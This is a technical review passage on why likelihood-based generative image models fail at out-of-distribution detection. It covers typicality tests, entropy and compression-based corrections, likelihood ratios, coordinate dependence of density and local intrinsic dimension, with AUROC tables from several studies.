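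This result partly supports the typical-set view and partly weakens it. Guth and colleagues reason that images with such low densities can turn up in a finite collection only if they occupy an enormously larger volume, as in the coin example. But if ordinary images differ this much in density, an image's distance from the average is weak evidence that it is unusual.

Wang and colleagues tested a two-sided rule on single images. The rule ranks an image as stranger the further its likelihood is from the median likelihood of the familiar images. The table gives the AUROC for PixelCNN++ and, where the training data is TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet), for a similar model called PixelSNAIL. The last column is for a different test that they designed.

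| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The two-sided rule removes the worst failures, but its 0.69 on the central case is far below the perfect detection seen with batches of ten. It also detects faces less well than the old rule does. Faces score lower than CIFAR-10 photographs under this model, so the old rule flags them correctly, while the two-sided rule also treats high-scoring photographs as suspicious.

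### Does a high score mean a bad model?

The white-noise test looks at the model's errors instead of its likelihoods. Subtract an autoregressive model's prediction of each colour value from the true value, scale the difference to unit variance, and the results for a familiar image should be uncorrelated with one another, like white noise. An unfamiliar image leaves structure behind. In the residuals of a CIFAR-10 model, for instance, the outlines of a face are still visible. The test adds up the squared correlations $\hat\rho_l$ between residuals that are $l$ steps apart:

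$$Q = d\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

For images, Wang and colleagues keep only the steps that correspond to vertical neighbours, because the others mostly add noise. A large $Q$ marks an image as unfamiliar.

They conclude that if a sound test built from the same model can pick out house numbers, the failure of plain likelihood does not prove that the model has learned the wrong distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject this conclusion and attribute the failure to the models' poor fit to the data.

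The inference is weaker than it looks from the scores. The test only requires a model to predict each value's mean well, and a model can do that while its densities are badly wrong. With a simple linear model, the same test scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Wang and colleagues themselves take this as a sign that low-level statistics are enough to solve these benchmarks. When they compared CIFAR-10 with only the CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in it, the score of the test based on PixelCNN++ fell to 0.58.

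They also report that a plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 fails in the same way as the neural models, with an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN for one-sided likelihood. If so, the problem isn't limited to deep networks. But the Gaussian that Just and Ghosal fitted separated the same two datasets perfectly. These results can hardly both hold unless the two groups prepared the images or fitted the model differently, so this argument is best left aside.

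Another of their experiments is more convincing because the true distribution was available. They generated 80,000 training images from a VAE, then made unfamiliar images by setting half of the VAE's hidden code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian. The VAE assigned these images higher likelihoods, and so did a PixelCNN++ trained on the 80,000 images, as a correct model should. So for some distributions, a high score on strange inputs is the right answer. The experiment doesn't show whether this is true of real photographs and house numbers.

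### Strange images inside the typical set

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two easy ways to move unfamiliar images into the typical set. This should be difficult if those images score well because they lie outside it.

The first works on the noise behind the image. They trained a Glow on FashionMNIST with a 768-dimensional Gaussian, mapped unfamiliar images to their noise vectors $z$, and rescaled each vector to put it exactly on the shell:

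$$z' = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad d = 768$$

Mapping $z'$ back gave a picture similar to the original. So the shell contains recognizable pictures of things absent from the training data, and a test that checks only the distance from the centre will not flag them.

The second way is to change the contrast. Doubling the contrast of the house numbers made their likelihoods match those of CIFAR-10 images under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. With batches of ten, the AUROC of the typicality test fell from 0.999 to 0.272, so the altered house numbers looked more typical than real CIFAR-10 photographs. Neither trick requires knowledge of the model's parameters. The problem also occurs without tampering, since the unaltered CIFAR images already matched the likelihoods of CelebA images under the Glow trained on CelebA.

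Defenders of the typical-set view can reply that the typical set, by definition, contains nearly everything a model generates but can also contain a great deal more. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a string of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has a surprisal of 97.1 bits, exactly the average for 100 flips. The string therefore belongs to the coin's typical set, though nobody who saw it would believe that the flips were independent. Nalisnick and colleagues state that their test can likewise fail when the typical set of the unfamiliar source lies inside the model's own. The typical-set view can still explain why high-density images go unsampled, but passing the test doesn't show that an input is familiar.

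Zhang and colleagues also give a possible defense of the typical-set view. The noise vectors of unfamiliar images point in particular directions, and their coordinates are more correlated than those of familiar images. In 768 dimensions, a random point on the shell has a chance below 10⁻⁴⁵ of falling within 60 degrees of a given direction. Images of house numbers could therefore lie on the shell and the model would still almost never generate them. The argument about volume still holds, but it now applies to small regions inside the typical set as well as outside it.

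A detector can use those directions. Zhang and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between a batch's noise vectors and the Gaussian, which takes the correlations into account, and detected the high-contrast house numbers perfectly with batches of five. But when distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, their method reached an AUROC of only about 0.7 with batches of 200. They attributed this mainly to the model, which had not learned CIFAR-10 well enough to generate meaningful images.

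## Simple inputs score well: entropy and complexity

The typicality test compares an input's likelihood with the entropy of the training data. It does not use the entropy of the incoming data, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) consider the more important of the two in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. They argue that likelihood combines how familiar an input is with how simple it is, so a simple enough input can get a high likelihood however unfamiliar it is.

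### Two costs in one score

As in the horse race, the average cost of scoring data from a source $Q$ with a model $p_\theta$ is the data's entropy plus the KL divergence, which measures their mismatch with the model. In terms of log-likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

If the model fits the training source $P$ perfectly, the mismatch for familiar data is zero and only $H(P)$ remains. Unfamiliar data then get a better average score whenever

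$$H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) < H(P)$$

Two Gaussians show how easily this can happen. The table gives negative log-likelihoods in nats per dimension, and the second parameter of each Gaussian is its variance.

| Perfect model of | Data from | Mismatch | Entropy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | 0 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.25) | 0.318 | 0.726 | 1.044 |
| N(0, 0.25) | N(0, 0.25) | 0 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
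| N(0, 0.25) | N(0, 1) | 0.807 | 1.419 | 2.226 |

Under the wide model, mismatch adds 0.318 nats to the narrow data's average negative log-likelihood, but their lower entropy reduces it by 0.693, so they score better than the model's own data. Under the narrow model, the wide data score worse than the model's own data because their higher entropy and the mismatch both raise the average. The effect occurs in only one direction, as it does with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, even though each model fits its own data perfectly.

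An advantage on average need not hold for most individual inputs. In one dimension, a draw from the narrow Gaussian beats a draw from the wide one only about 70% of the time. Let $\mu$ be the average gap in log-likelihood between an unfamiliar and a familiar input, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that gap. For a positive $\mu$, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to get

$$\Pr(\text{unfamiliar input scores higher}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

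With $d$ independent dimensions, the right-hand side for the two Gaussians is about $1 - 3.78/d$. At $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is more than 99.8%. Real pixels depend on one another, so image log-likelihoods can vary more, but a large enough gap in entropy would still outweigh this variation.

The decomposition holds for every model, so it can't by itself show that entropy explains the high scores. That depends on the sizes of the two terms, which nobody has measured for photographs and house numbers. The 2018 Glow results give a partial answer. House numbers took 0.33 fewer bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN than under the CIFAR-10 model, so mismatch must account for at least 0.33 of the bits per dimension they took under the CIFAR-10 model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to compare the two terms properly but left this for later work, because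 entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The two Gaussians overlap everywhere, but a perfect model of CIFAR-10 might give house numbers a density of zero. The mismatch would then be infinite, and lower entropy could not offset it. Real models give house numbers high scores, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

### Is it just variance?

Nalisnick and colleagues had already proposed a narrower explanation in 2018. They approximated the model's log-density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$ and assumed that both sources have their mean there. Averaging over each source cancels the constant and linear terms, which leaves

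$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\right\}$$

Here $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices of the two sources, and $\nabla^2$ measures the curvature of the log-density. Where the log-density curves downwards, the source with the smaller variance gets the higher average score. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is −1 and the variances differ by −0.75, so the formula gives 0.375 nats. This exactly matches the gap between 1.419 and 1.044 because a Gaussian's log-density is quadratic.

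For the version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the differences between the two datasets' variances in the three colour channels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and variances summed over all 1,024 pixel positions, the variances were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is lower in every channel, and the weights are squares and can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. That would explain why neither averaging five models nor stopping training early made any difference.

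Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. ImageNet has a larger variance than either, which fits the finding that a Glow model trained on ImageNet gave both datasets higher likelihoods than ImageNet itself. The researchers also greyed images by moving every pixel value towards 128, which reduces the variance without changing what the images depict. This raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

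The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The quadratic must hold across the whole spread of images, although it is accurate only near $x_0$.
- The two means must be equal. In fact they differed by up to nearly 38 brightness levels out of 256 at some positions.
- The flow must stretch space equally everywhere, which an ordinary Glow does not.
- The logarithm of the noise density must curve downwards, as it does for a Gaussian.

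Greying an image also makes it easier to compress, so the greying test can't separate low variance from simplicity. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) separates them by adding faint noise to SVHN's house numbers. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the noisy house numbers scored lower than CIFAR-10's photographs. The paper gives the noise's variance as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two brightness levels.

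Variance therefore can't be the whole explanation. Faint noise hardly changes an image's variance, but it makes pixels in smooth areas harder to predict from their neighbours.

### Measuring simplicity by file size

Entropy is a property of a source, so it can't describe the simplicity of a single image. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used the size of a compressed file instead. The ideal measure would be the length of the shortest program that produces the image, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm can compute that in general. Any lossless compressor gives an upper bound. They divided the compressed length in bits by the number of values in the image:

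$$L(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{d}$$

"Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models" estimates an image's complexity from its compressed size, using PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF. It also reports the likelihoods that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to twelve collections of images. Plain colours scored highest, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing on blank backgrounds. Traffic signs and random noise scored lowest.

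In a more controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the whole image. The likelihood rose at every step, although only the coarseness of the pattern changed.

Across all the collections, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Including extremes such as blank images and pure noise makes a strong correlation easier to get, but Lu and colleagues also found the pattern among CIFAR-10 test images alone, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, and likelihood under PixelCNN++.

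Newer kinds of model behave similarly. Karczewski and colleagues measured a 97% correlation between a diffusion model's log-density and the PNG size of face images, although they blurred the faces to seven degrees, which widened the range of sizes. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in rectified flows, a family related to diffusion models.

Some models assign higher likelihood to simple images even when trained on none. Lu and colleagues trained models on a single CIFAR-10 image, the one to which their earlier models had assigned the lowest likelihood. Glow and iGPT, an autoregressive image model, still ranked the test images from simple to complex. Their rank correlations with a model trained on the full dataset were at least 0.84 for Glow and 0.94 for iGPT. The correlation for PixelCNN++ was only 0.13, and its ranking depended more on resemblance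 to the training image. An untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48, so part of the effect comes from its architecture. The entropy decomposition alone doesn't predict these results, since a perfect model of one cluttered picture needn't assign higher likelihood to plain ones.

### Subtracting the simplicity

If simplicity inflates the score, one remedy is to subtract it. Serrà and colleagues defined

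$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

A high $S$ means that the trained model uses many more bits to encode the image than a general-purpose compressor would suggest. The table gives the AUROC for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor for $S$. The scores in the middle column use only file size, with larger files counted as more suspicious.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Compressed size alone | $S$ |
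|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.716 |

Likelihood is almost exactly as bad as file size at flagging house numbers as unfamiliar, but it is much better at flagging traffic signs, so the model has learned something about photographs that a compressor lacks. Subtracting one score from the other makes this clearer.

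The gains on similar photographs are smaller than they look, because Serrà and colleagues compared each collection with the CIFAR-10 training images. Even CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 in that comparison. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and 0.514 for the CIFAR-10 test images.

The choice of compressor also matters. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

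### Why a ratio cancels the entropy

A compressor that uses $dL(x)$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-dL(x)}$. Subtracting file size is therefore the same as dividing the model's likelihood by that of a second, more general model. This makes $S$ a *likelihood ratio*, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem showed why such ratios help. If $r$ is the reference model, applying the decomposition to both models gives

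$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r) + H(Q) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy of the incoming data drops out because it affects both models equally. It does so only on average, so individual images can still deviate. The detector now depends on how well the reference model fits. For a perfect main model, familiar data have the higher average ratio only if

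$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,r) < \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

For the log-ratio to rank familiar data above unfamiliar data, it is enough that the reference fits the unfamiliar data at least as well as the familiar data. In the Gaussian example, a very broad reference such as N(0, 4) does not meet this condition. The wide, familiar data get an average log-ratio of 0.318 and the narrow, unfamiliar data get 0.599, so the unfamiliar data still score higher. With a narrow reference, N(0, 0.25), the averages are 0.807 for the familiar data and −0.318 for the unfamiliar data, which is the right order. A reference model must therefore cover every possible input and also give simple inputs high probability, as a good compressor does.

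*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) compares three references: a background model trained on randomly altered copies of the training images, a method from Ren and colleagues (2019); a general image model; and the JPEG2000 compressor. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Background model | General image model | JPEG2000 |
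|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.542 | 0.751 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.657 | 0.941 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.383 | 0.814 | 0.360 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.950 | 0.081 |

Of the three models, only the general one stayed above 0.6 on every pair tested. This is consistent with the condition above, since a model of images in general should fit most unfamiliar photographs reasonably well. The background model learned from altered versions of the familiar data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fit anything else.

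The last row shows that a correction can make a working detector fail. Kim and Yoon found the same with a Glow trained on SVHN. Plain likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.992, but subtracting PNG size reduced this to 0.527, and dividing by a background model reduced it to 0.108. With ResFlow, another type of flow, the same two corrections did little harm, giving AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.964.

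Osada and colleagues recorded the file size and the noise term of the flow's likelihood for each training image, then fitted a simple density model to these pairs of numbers instead of using a fixed subtraction. An image counts as strange if its pair is unusual. With Glow, this method scored 0.915 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.832 against CelebA. They tested only differences between whole datasets, not whether the method can recognize a new kind of object in otherwise similar pictures.

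*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) takes its reference from the diffusion model itself. A diffusion model predicts faint noise more accurately in simple images, even unfamiliar ones, so its errors at low noise levels mostly reflect the image's complexity. The method compares those errors with the average over all noise levels. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, this raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000.

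On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best version raised the score only from 0.941 to 0.964. The starting score is surprisingly high, because the paper also reports larger errors for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN at all noise levels, which should have put the score below 0.5. The result for clothing and digits is therefore clearer evidence.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

A more direct test of the entropy account is to change the entropy and watch the score. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images, left CIFAR-10 alone, and scored both with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC started very low and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They derived a lower bound on the average log-likelihood advantage of the familiar data when the noise has variance $\sigma^2$:

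$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The first term is the lowest entropy the noisy images can have, and it grows with the noise. The bound leaves out the mismatch between the noisy images and the model, but that mismatch can only increase the advantage.

Entropy can explain why detection succeeded at this noise level. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.56 brightness levels, has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per colour value. An image with this noise added has at least that much entropy, so no model could average fewer than 3.4 bits on the noisy house numbers. The 2018 Glow averaged 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the noise alone was enough to remove nearly all of the house numbers' advantage.

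This experiment supports the entropy account, but it isn't a usable detector, because one would have to know in advance which images to disturb. Kim and Yoon therefore add more noise to images that are less similar to the training data. To measure similarity, they use a separate network, ResNet-152, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, which turns each image into a list of features. The similarity $\lambda$ compares an image's features with those of the closest training image. The method adds noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, and scores the result with the flow.

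They also tried discarding the image and giving the flow only the noise. The table shows the AUROC with ResFlow.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

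Noise alone did slightly better than the noisy image on all four pairs. Similarity without any flow did better still, and Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat it. They take the success of pure noise as evidence that entropy governs likelihood more than content does. The flow does respond strongly to the amount of noise, but in the noise-only version the similarity measure already determines the result, and the flow only converts it into a likelihood. Almost any function that falls as the noise gets stronger would work as well.

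They tried to isolate the flow's contribution by replacing the similarities with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN, the combined method then reached 0.816 on CIFAR-10, 0.819 on CIFAR-100 and 0.785 on CelebA, so the likelihood had added information. But likelihood alone scored at least 0.995 on these pairs, much better than the combination. The test doesn't include the pairs on which likelihood fails.

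Another experiment by Kim and Yoon shows the limits of entropy as an explanation. They gave pure noise of increasing strength to Glow models trained on different datasets and recorded the strength at which detection began to succeed. The models trained on faces and on SVHN detected the noise at about the same low strength, while the CIFAR-10 model needed much stronger noise. Kim and Yoon consider faces about as high in entropy as CIFAR-10 photographs, so they attribute the difference between those two models to the mismatch term, which their bound leaves out.

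## Density is not probability: coordinates and thin regions

Two further explanations assume continuous data, for which a model's score is a density. A density is a probability divided by a volume, so a score can be high because the volume is small. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the volume depends on how one represents the data. Kamkari and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images with high scores lie in regions with almost no volume.

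### The same cubes on three scales

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and the side length $x$ has density $2x$. An inspector could record the side length, the area of a face or the volume. Each number determines the other two, so the records contain the same information, but the three quantities have different densities.

| Recorded quantity | Density, in terms of $x$ | Cube with 0.2 m sides | Cube with 0.8 m sides |
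|---|---|---|---|
| Side, $x$ | $2x$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Face area, $x^2$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume, $x^3$ | $2/(3x)$ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

A rule that flags low densities would pick out the small cubes if the inspector recorded sides, the large ones if the inspector recorded volumes, and none in particular for areas. The numbers follow from the change-of-variables formula that flows also use. For an invertible map $f$,

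$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. The slope of cubing is $3x^2$, which is 0.12 at 0.2 m and 1.92 at 0.8 m. Dividing the side-length densities, 0.4 and 1.6, by these slopes gives the last row. Probabilities do not change, so the roughly 0.8% of cubes with sides between 0.19 and 0.21 m are the same cubes that have volumes between 0.0069 and 0.0093 cubic metres.

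The inspector knows the true density throughout, so better modelling would not help. The effect can also be large for real images. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. This changed the scores by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. One photograph's score can therefore shift relative to another's by more than the 1.075 bits per dimension that separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN under the 2018 Glow model. They did not measure the shift for SVHN, so it is unclear whether the conversion would reverse the ranking of the two datasets.

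### Any ranking one likes

Recording the face area made all the densities equal. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar map exists in any number of dimensions, under mild conditions. It replaces each coordinate with the share of the distribution that lies below it, given the coordinates that come before:

$$f(x)_d = P(X_d \le x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})$$

The new coordinates are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and a likelihood threshold can't distinguish between inputs. The typicality test also fails, because every input has a log-density of 0 and the entropy is also 0, which makes every batch look perfectly typical.

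Another construction produces any ranking at all. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that never drops below some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace that one with

$$f(x)_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

This stretches the last coordinate by a factor of $p/s$. Dividing the old density $p$ by that factor gives the new density, $s$. In the cube factory, choosing $s = 2/(3x)$ gives the map from side to volume.

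Someone could use this to make a detector fail. If a region contains 5% of the data, all of it normal, and $s$ is 0.1 there and 1 everywhere else, with a smooth transition between them, a likelihood threshold will flag the normal region and pass the real anomalies. The typicality test makes the same mistake, because the entropy is 0.115 nats, which puts inputs in the region 2.19 nats from the expected score and everything else, including the anomalies, only 0.115 nats away.

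Fixing the distribution in advance, as a flow does when it maps images to Gaussian noise, does not remove this freedom. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a continuous map can exchange the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates the space around the midpoint of the two points, and finally reverses the first step. The rotation is a half turn at the two points and gets smaller further out. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which images end up near its centre.

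### Should the coordinates matter?

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's verdict should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of representation, because being anomalous is a property of the object and the recorded numbers are only evidence about it. A perfect classifier already meets this standard because it can undo the change and apply its old rule.

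Abu Zaid (2022), in *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, considers the principle too strong, and reports that reviewers for the ICLR conference rejected the paper mainly because of it. Abu Zaid imagines scientists who study a particle whose state is uniform between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. They want to find the interval but can't measure a particle's state. They can only compare particles, so for each one they record the share of the others with a lower state. These shares are uniform wherever the interval lies, so the scientists can't find it however much data they collect. A detector that learns only from normal data and must give the same answer in all coordinates has the same problem, because it has to ignore how closely the data are spaced.

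So some coordinates must count as better than others, and there is a reasonable case for pixels. A small change in a pixel value is a small change in brightness, whereas the proofs use maps designed to make density misleading, and building them requires knowing the true density. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely transform inputs this way, but reply that cameras and image processing already transform the data for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection. Shrinking photographs to the size used in CIFAR-10 is one example.

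Both sides agree that a detector's assumptions should be explicit. Abu Zaid lists three conditions under which a density threshold makes sense: anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data, and are not too concentrated in space. Images of house numbers seem to break the third, since they vary much less than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Le Lan and Dinh favour a likelihood ratio whose reference model describes the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A plain density threshold can also be read as a ratio, with a uniform density as the reference. A uniform density over pixel values describes random noise, which plain likelihood detects well. But a ratio can still depend on the choice of coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues altered the images for their background model by replacing some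 pixels with uniform random values, and what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates.

Dauncey and colleagues use the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters, which coordinates don't affect. The stretching factor does not contain those parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. For the same reason, gradient training follows the same path in any coordinates, even though the resulting scores differ. Their detector measures the size of the gradient in each layer and flags images with unusual sizes. For a Glow trained on traffic signs, it detected single house-number images with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.347 for the typicality test. But a detector that doesn't depend on coordinates can still perform poorly. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, this one scored 0.557 on the same house numbers, compared with 0.901 for typicality.

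Because density depends on the choice of coordinates, it isn't guaranteed to track how unusual an input is, but we can't predict from this alone in which direction a ranking will be wrong. Nearly all the experiments used ordinary pixel values, and in those coordinates simpler images scored too high.

### High density, little mass

Le Lan and Dinh give an example in which a rare colour has a high density because it is concentrated in a small volume. They drew 15,625 pixels from a distribution they had designed. Nearly all were shades of black, spread evenly over a block of colour space 10 levels wide in each direction. About one in a thousand was white, from a block one level wide in each direction. White had roughly a thousandth of the probability in a thousandth of the volume, so its density was the same as black's. A dark grey that is hard to tell from black had the lowest density. A perfect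 density model would therefore flag the grey and pass the white pixels, which a person would notice at once.

Kamkari and colleagues think that something similar happens with images. Their illustration is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians with centres far apart:

$$p(x) = (1-\delta)\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\mu_{\text{in}},\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2,\sigma^2,\varepsilon^2)\right) + \delta\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\mu_{\text{out}},\mathrm{diag}(\varepsilon^2,\sigma^2,\varepsilon^2)\right)$$

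The main component stands for familiar data. It is wide in two directions and thin in the third, like a sheet. The other component stands for unfamiliar data and is wide in only one direction, like a needle. For a small $\delta$, the ratio of the densities at their centres is

$$\frac{p(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p(\mu_{\text{in}})} \approx \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

Let the wide spread $\sigma$ be 1, the thin spread $\varepsilon$ be 0.00001, and the needle's weight $\delta$ be 1 in 10,000. The needle has about 10,000 times less mass than the sheet but 100,000 times less volume, so its centre has ten times the density. Only one sample in 10,000 comes from the needle. Removing it would barely improve the training loss, since it lowers the log-likelihood of each familiar example by only 0.0001 nats.

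Images have thousands of dimensions, so the imbalance can be far greater. Suppose unfamiliar images vary in 100 fewer directions than familiar ones, and the region they occupy under the model is ten times thinner in each of those directions. Its volume is then smaller by a factor of $10^{100}$. Even if the region had a probability mass of only $10^{-50}$, its density would be about $10^{50}$ times that of the familiar region, yet nobody would ever see a sample from it.

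The entropy account gives the same answer for the sheet and the needle. The needle's entropy is lower than the sheet's by $\log 100{,}000$, or 11.5 nats, and its mismatch with the model is $-\log\delta$, or 9.2 nats. By the decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use, the needle's average log-density should be higher by 2.3 nats, a factor of ten in density. The geometric account also explains why so little mass is involved, and it provides a quantity that we can measure for a single image.

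### Local intrinsic dimension

That quantity is the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a given point. A circle drawn on a two-dimensional page has a local intrinsic dimension of 1 everywhere, because a point on it can move only along the curve. Many researchers believe that natural images also lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. For a trained model, one counts the directions in which its density spreads out around an image. The count is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the needle.

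Kamkari and colleagues link the dimension to probability mass by considering a small ball around the image. The mass inside the ball grows roughly as the radius raised to the power of the dimension. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the mass around a point on the one-dimensional needle and quadruples it around a point on the two-dimensional sheet. A low dimension thus suggests little mass nearby, even if the density at the point is high.

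This explains why house numbers are absent from a CIFAR-10 model's samples, since sampling depends on mass. It also explains the one-way pattern. If the unfamiliar images varied in more directions than the familiar ones, a high density over them would fill a large volume and add up to a large mass. The model would then generate such images often and have little mass left for its training data. Only simpler images can have a high density while taking up almost no mass.

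Kim and Yoon's noise experiment is also consistent with this explanation, although they interpret it in terms of entropy. Faint noise has components in every direction, so it pushes an image off a thin region and the image's density drops sharply. But they added noise only to the house numbers, and familiar images may also lie near a thin surface. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the region around the house numbers is thinner than the one around familiar images.

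### Counting directions in a trained model

A flow turns a noise vector into an image, and the singular values of its Jacobian matrix measure how far the image moves when the noise moves in each of $d$ directions. Kamkari and colleagues count the singular values above a small cutoff $\tau$. Without the cutoff, the count would always be $d$, because a flow is invertible and none of its singular values is zero.

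For a diffusion model, the method is to add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to make it more likely. These directions point back towards the surface, at right angles to it. The number of independent directions among them is an estimate of the number of thin directions, and subtracting it from $d$ gives an estimate of the surface's dimension.

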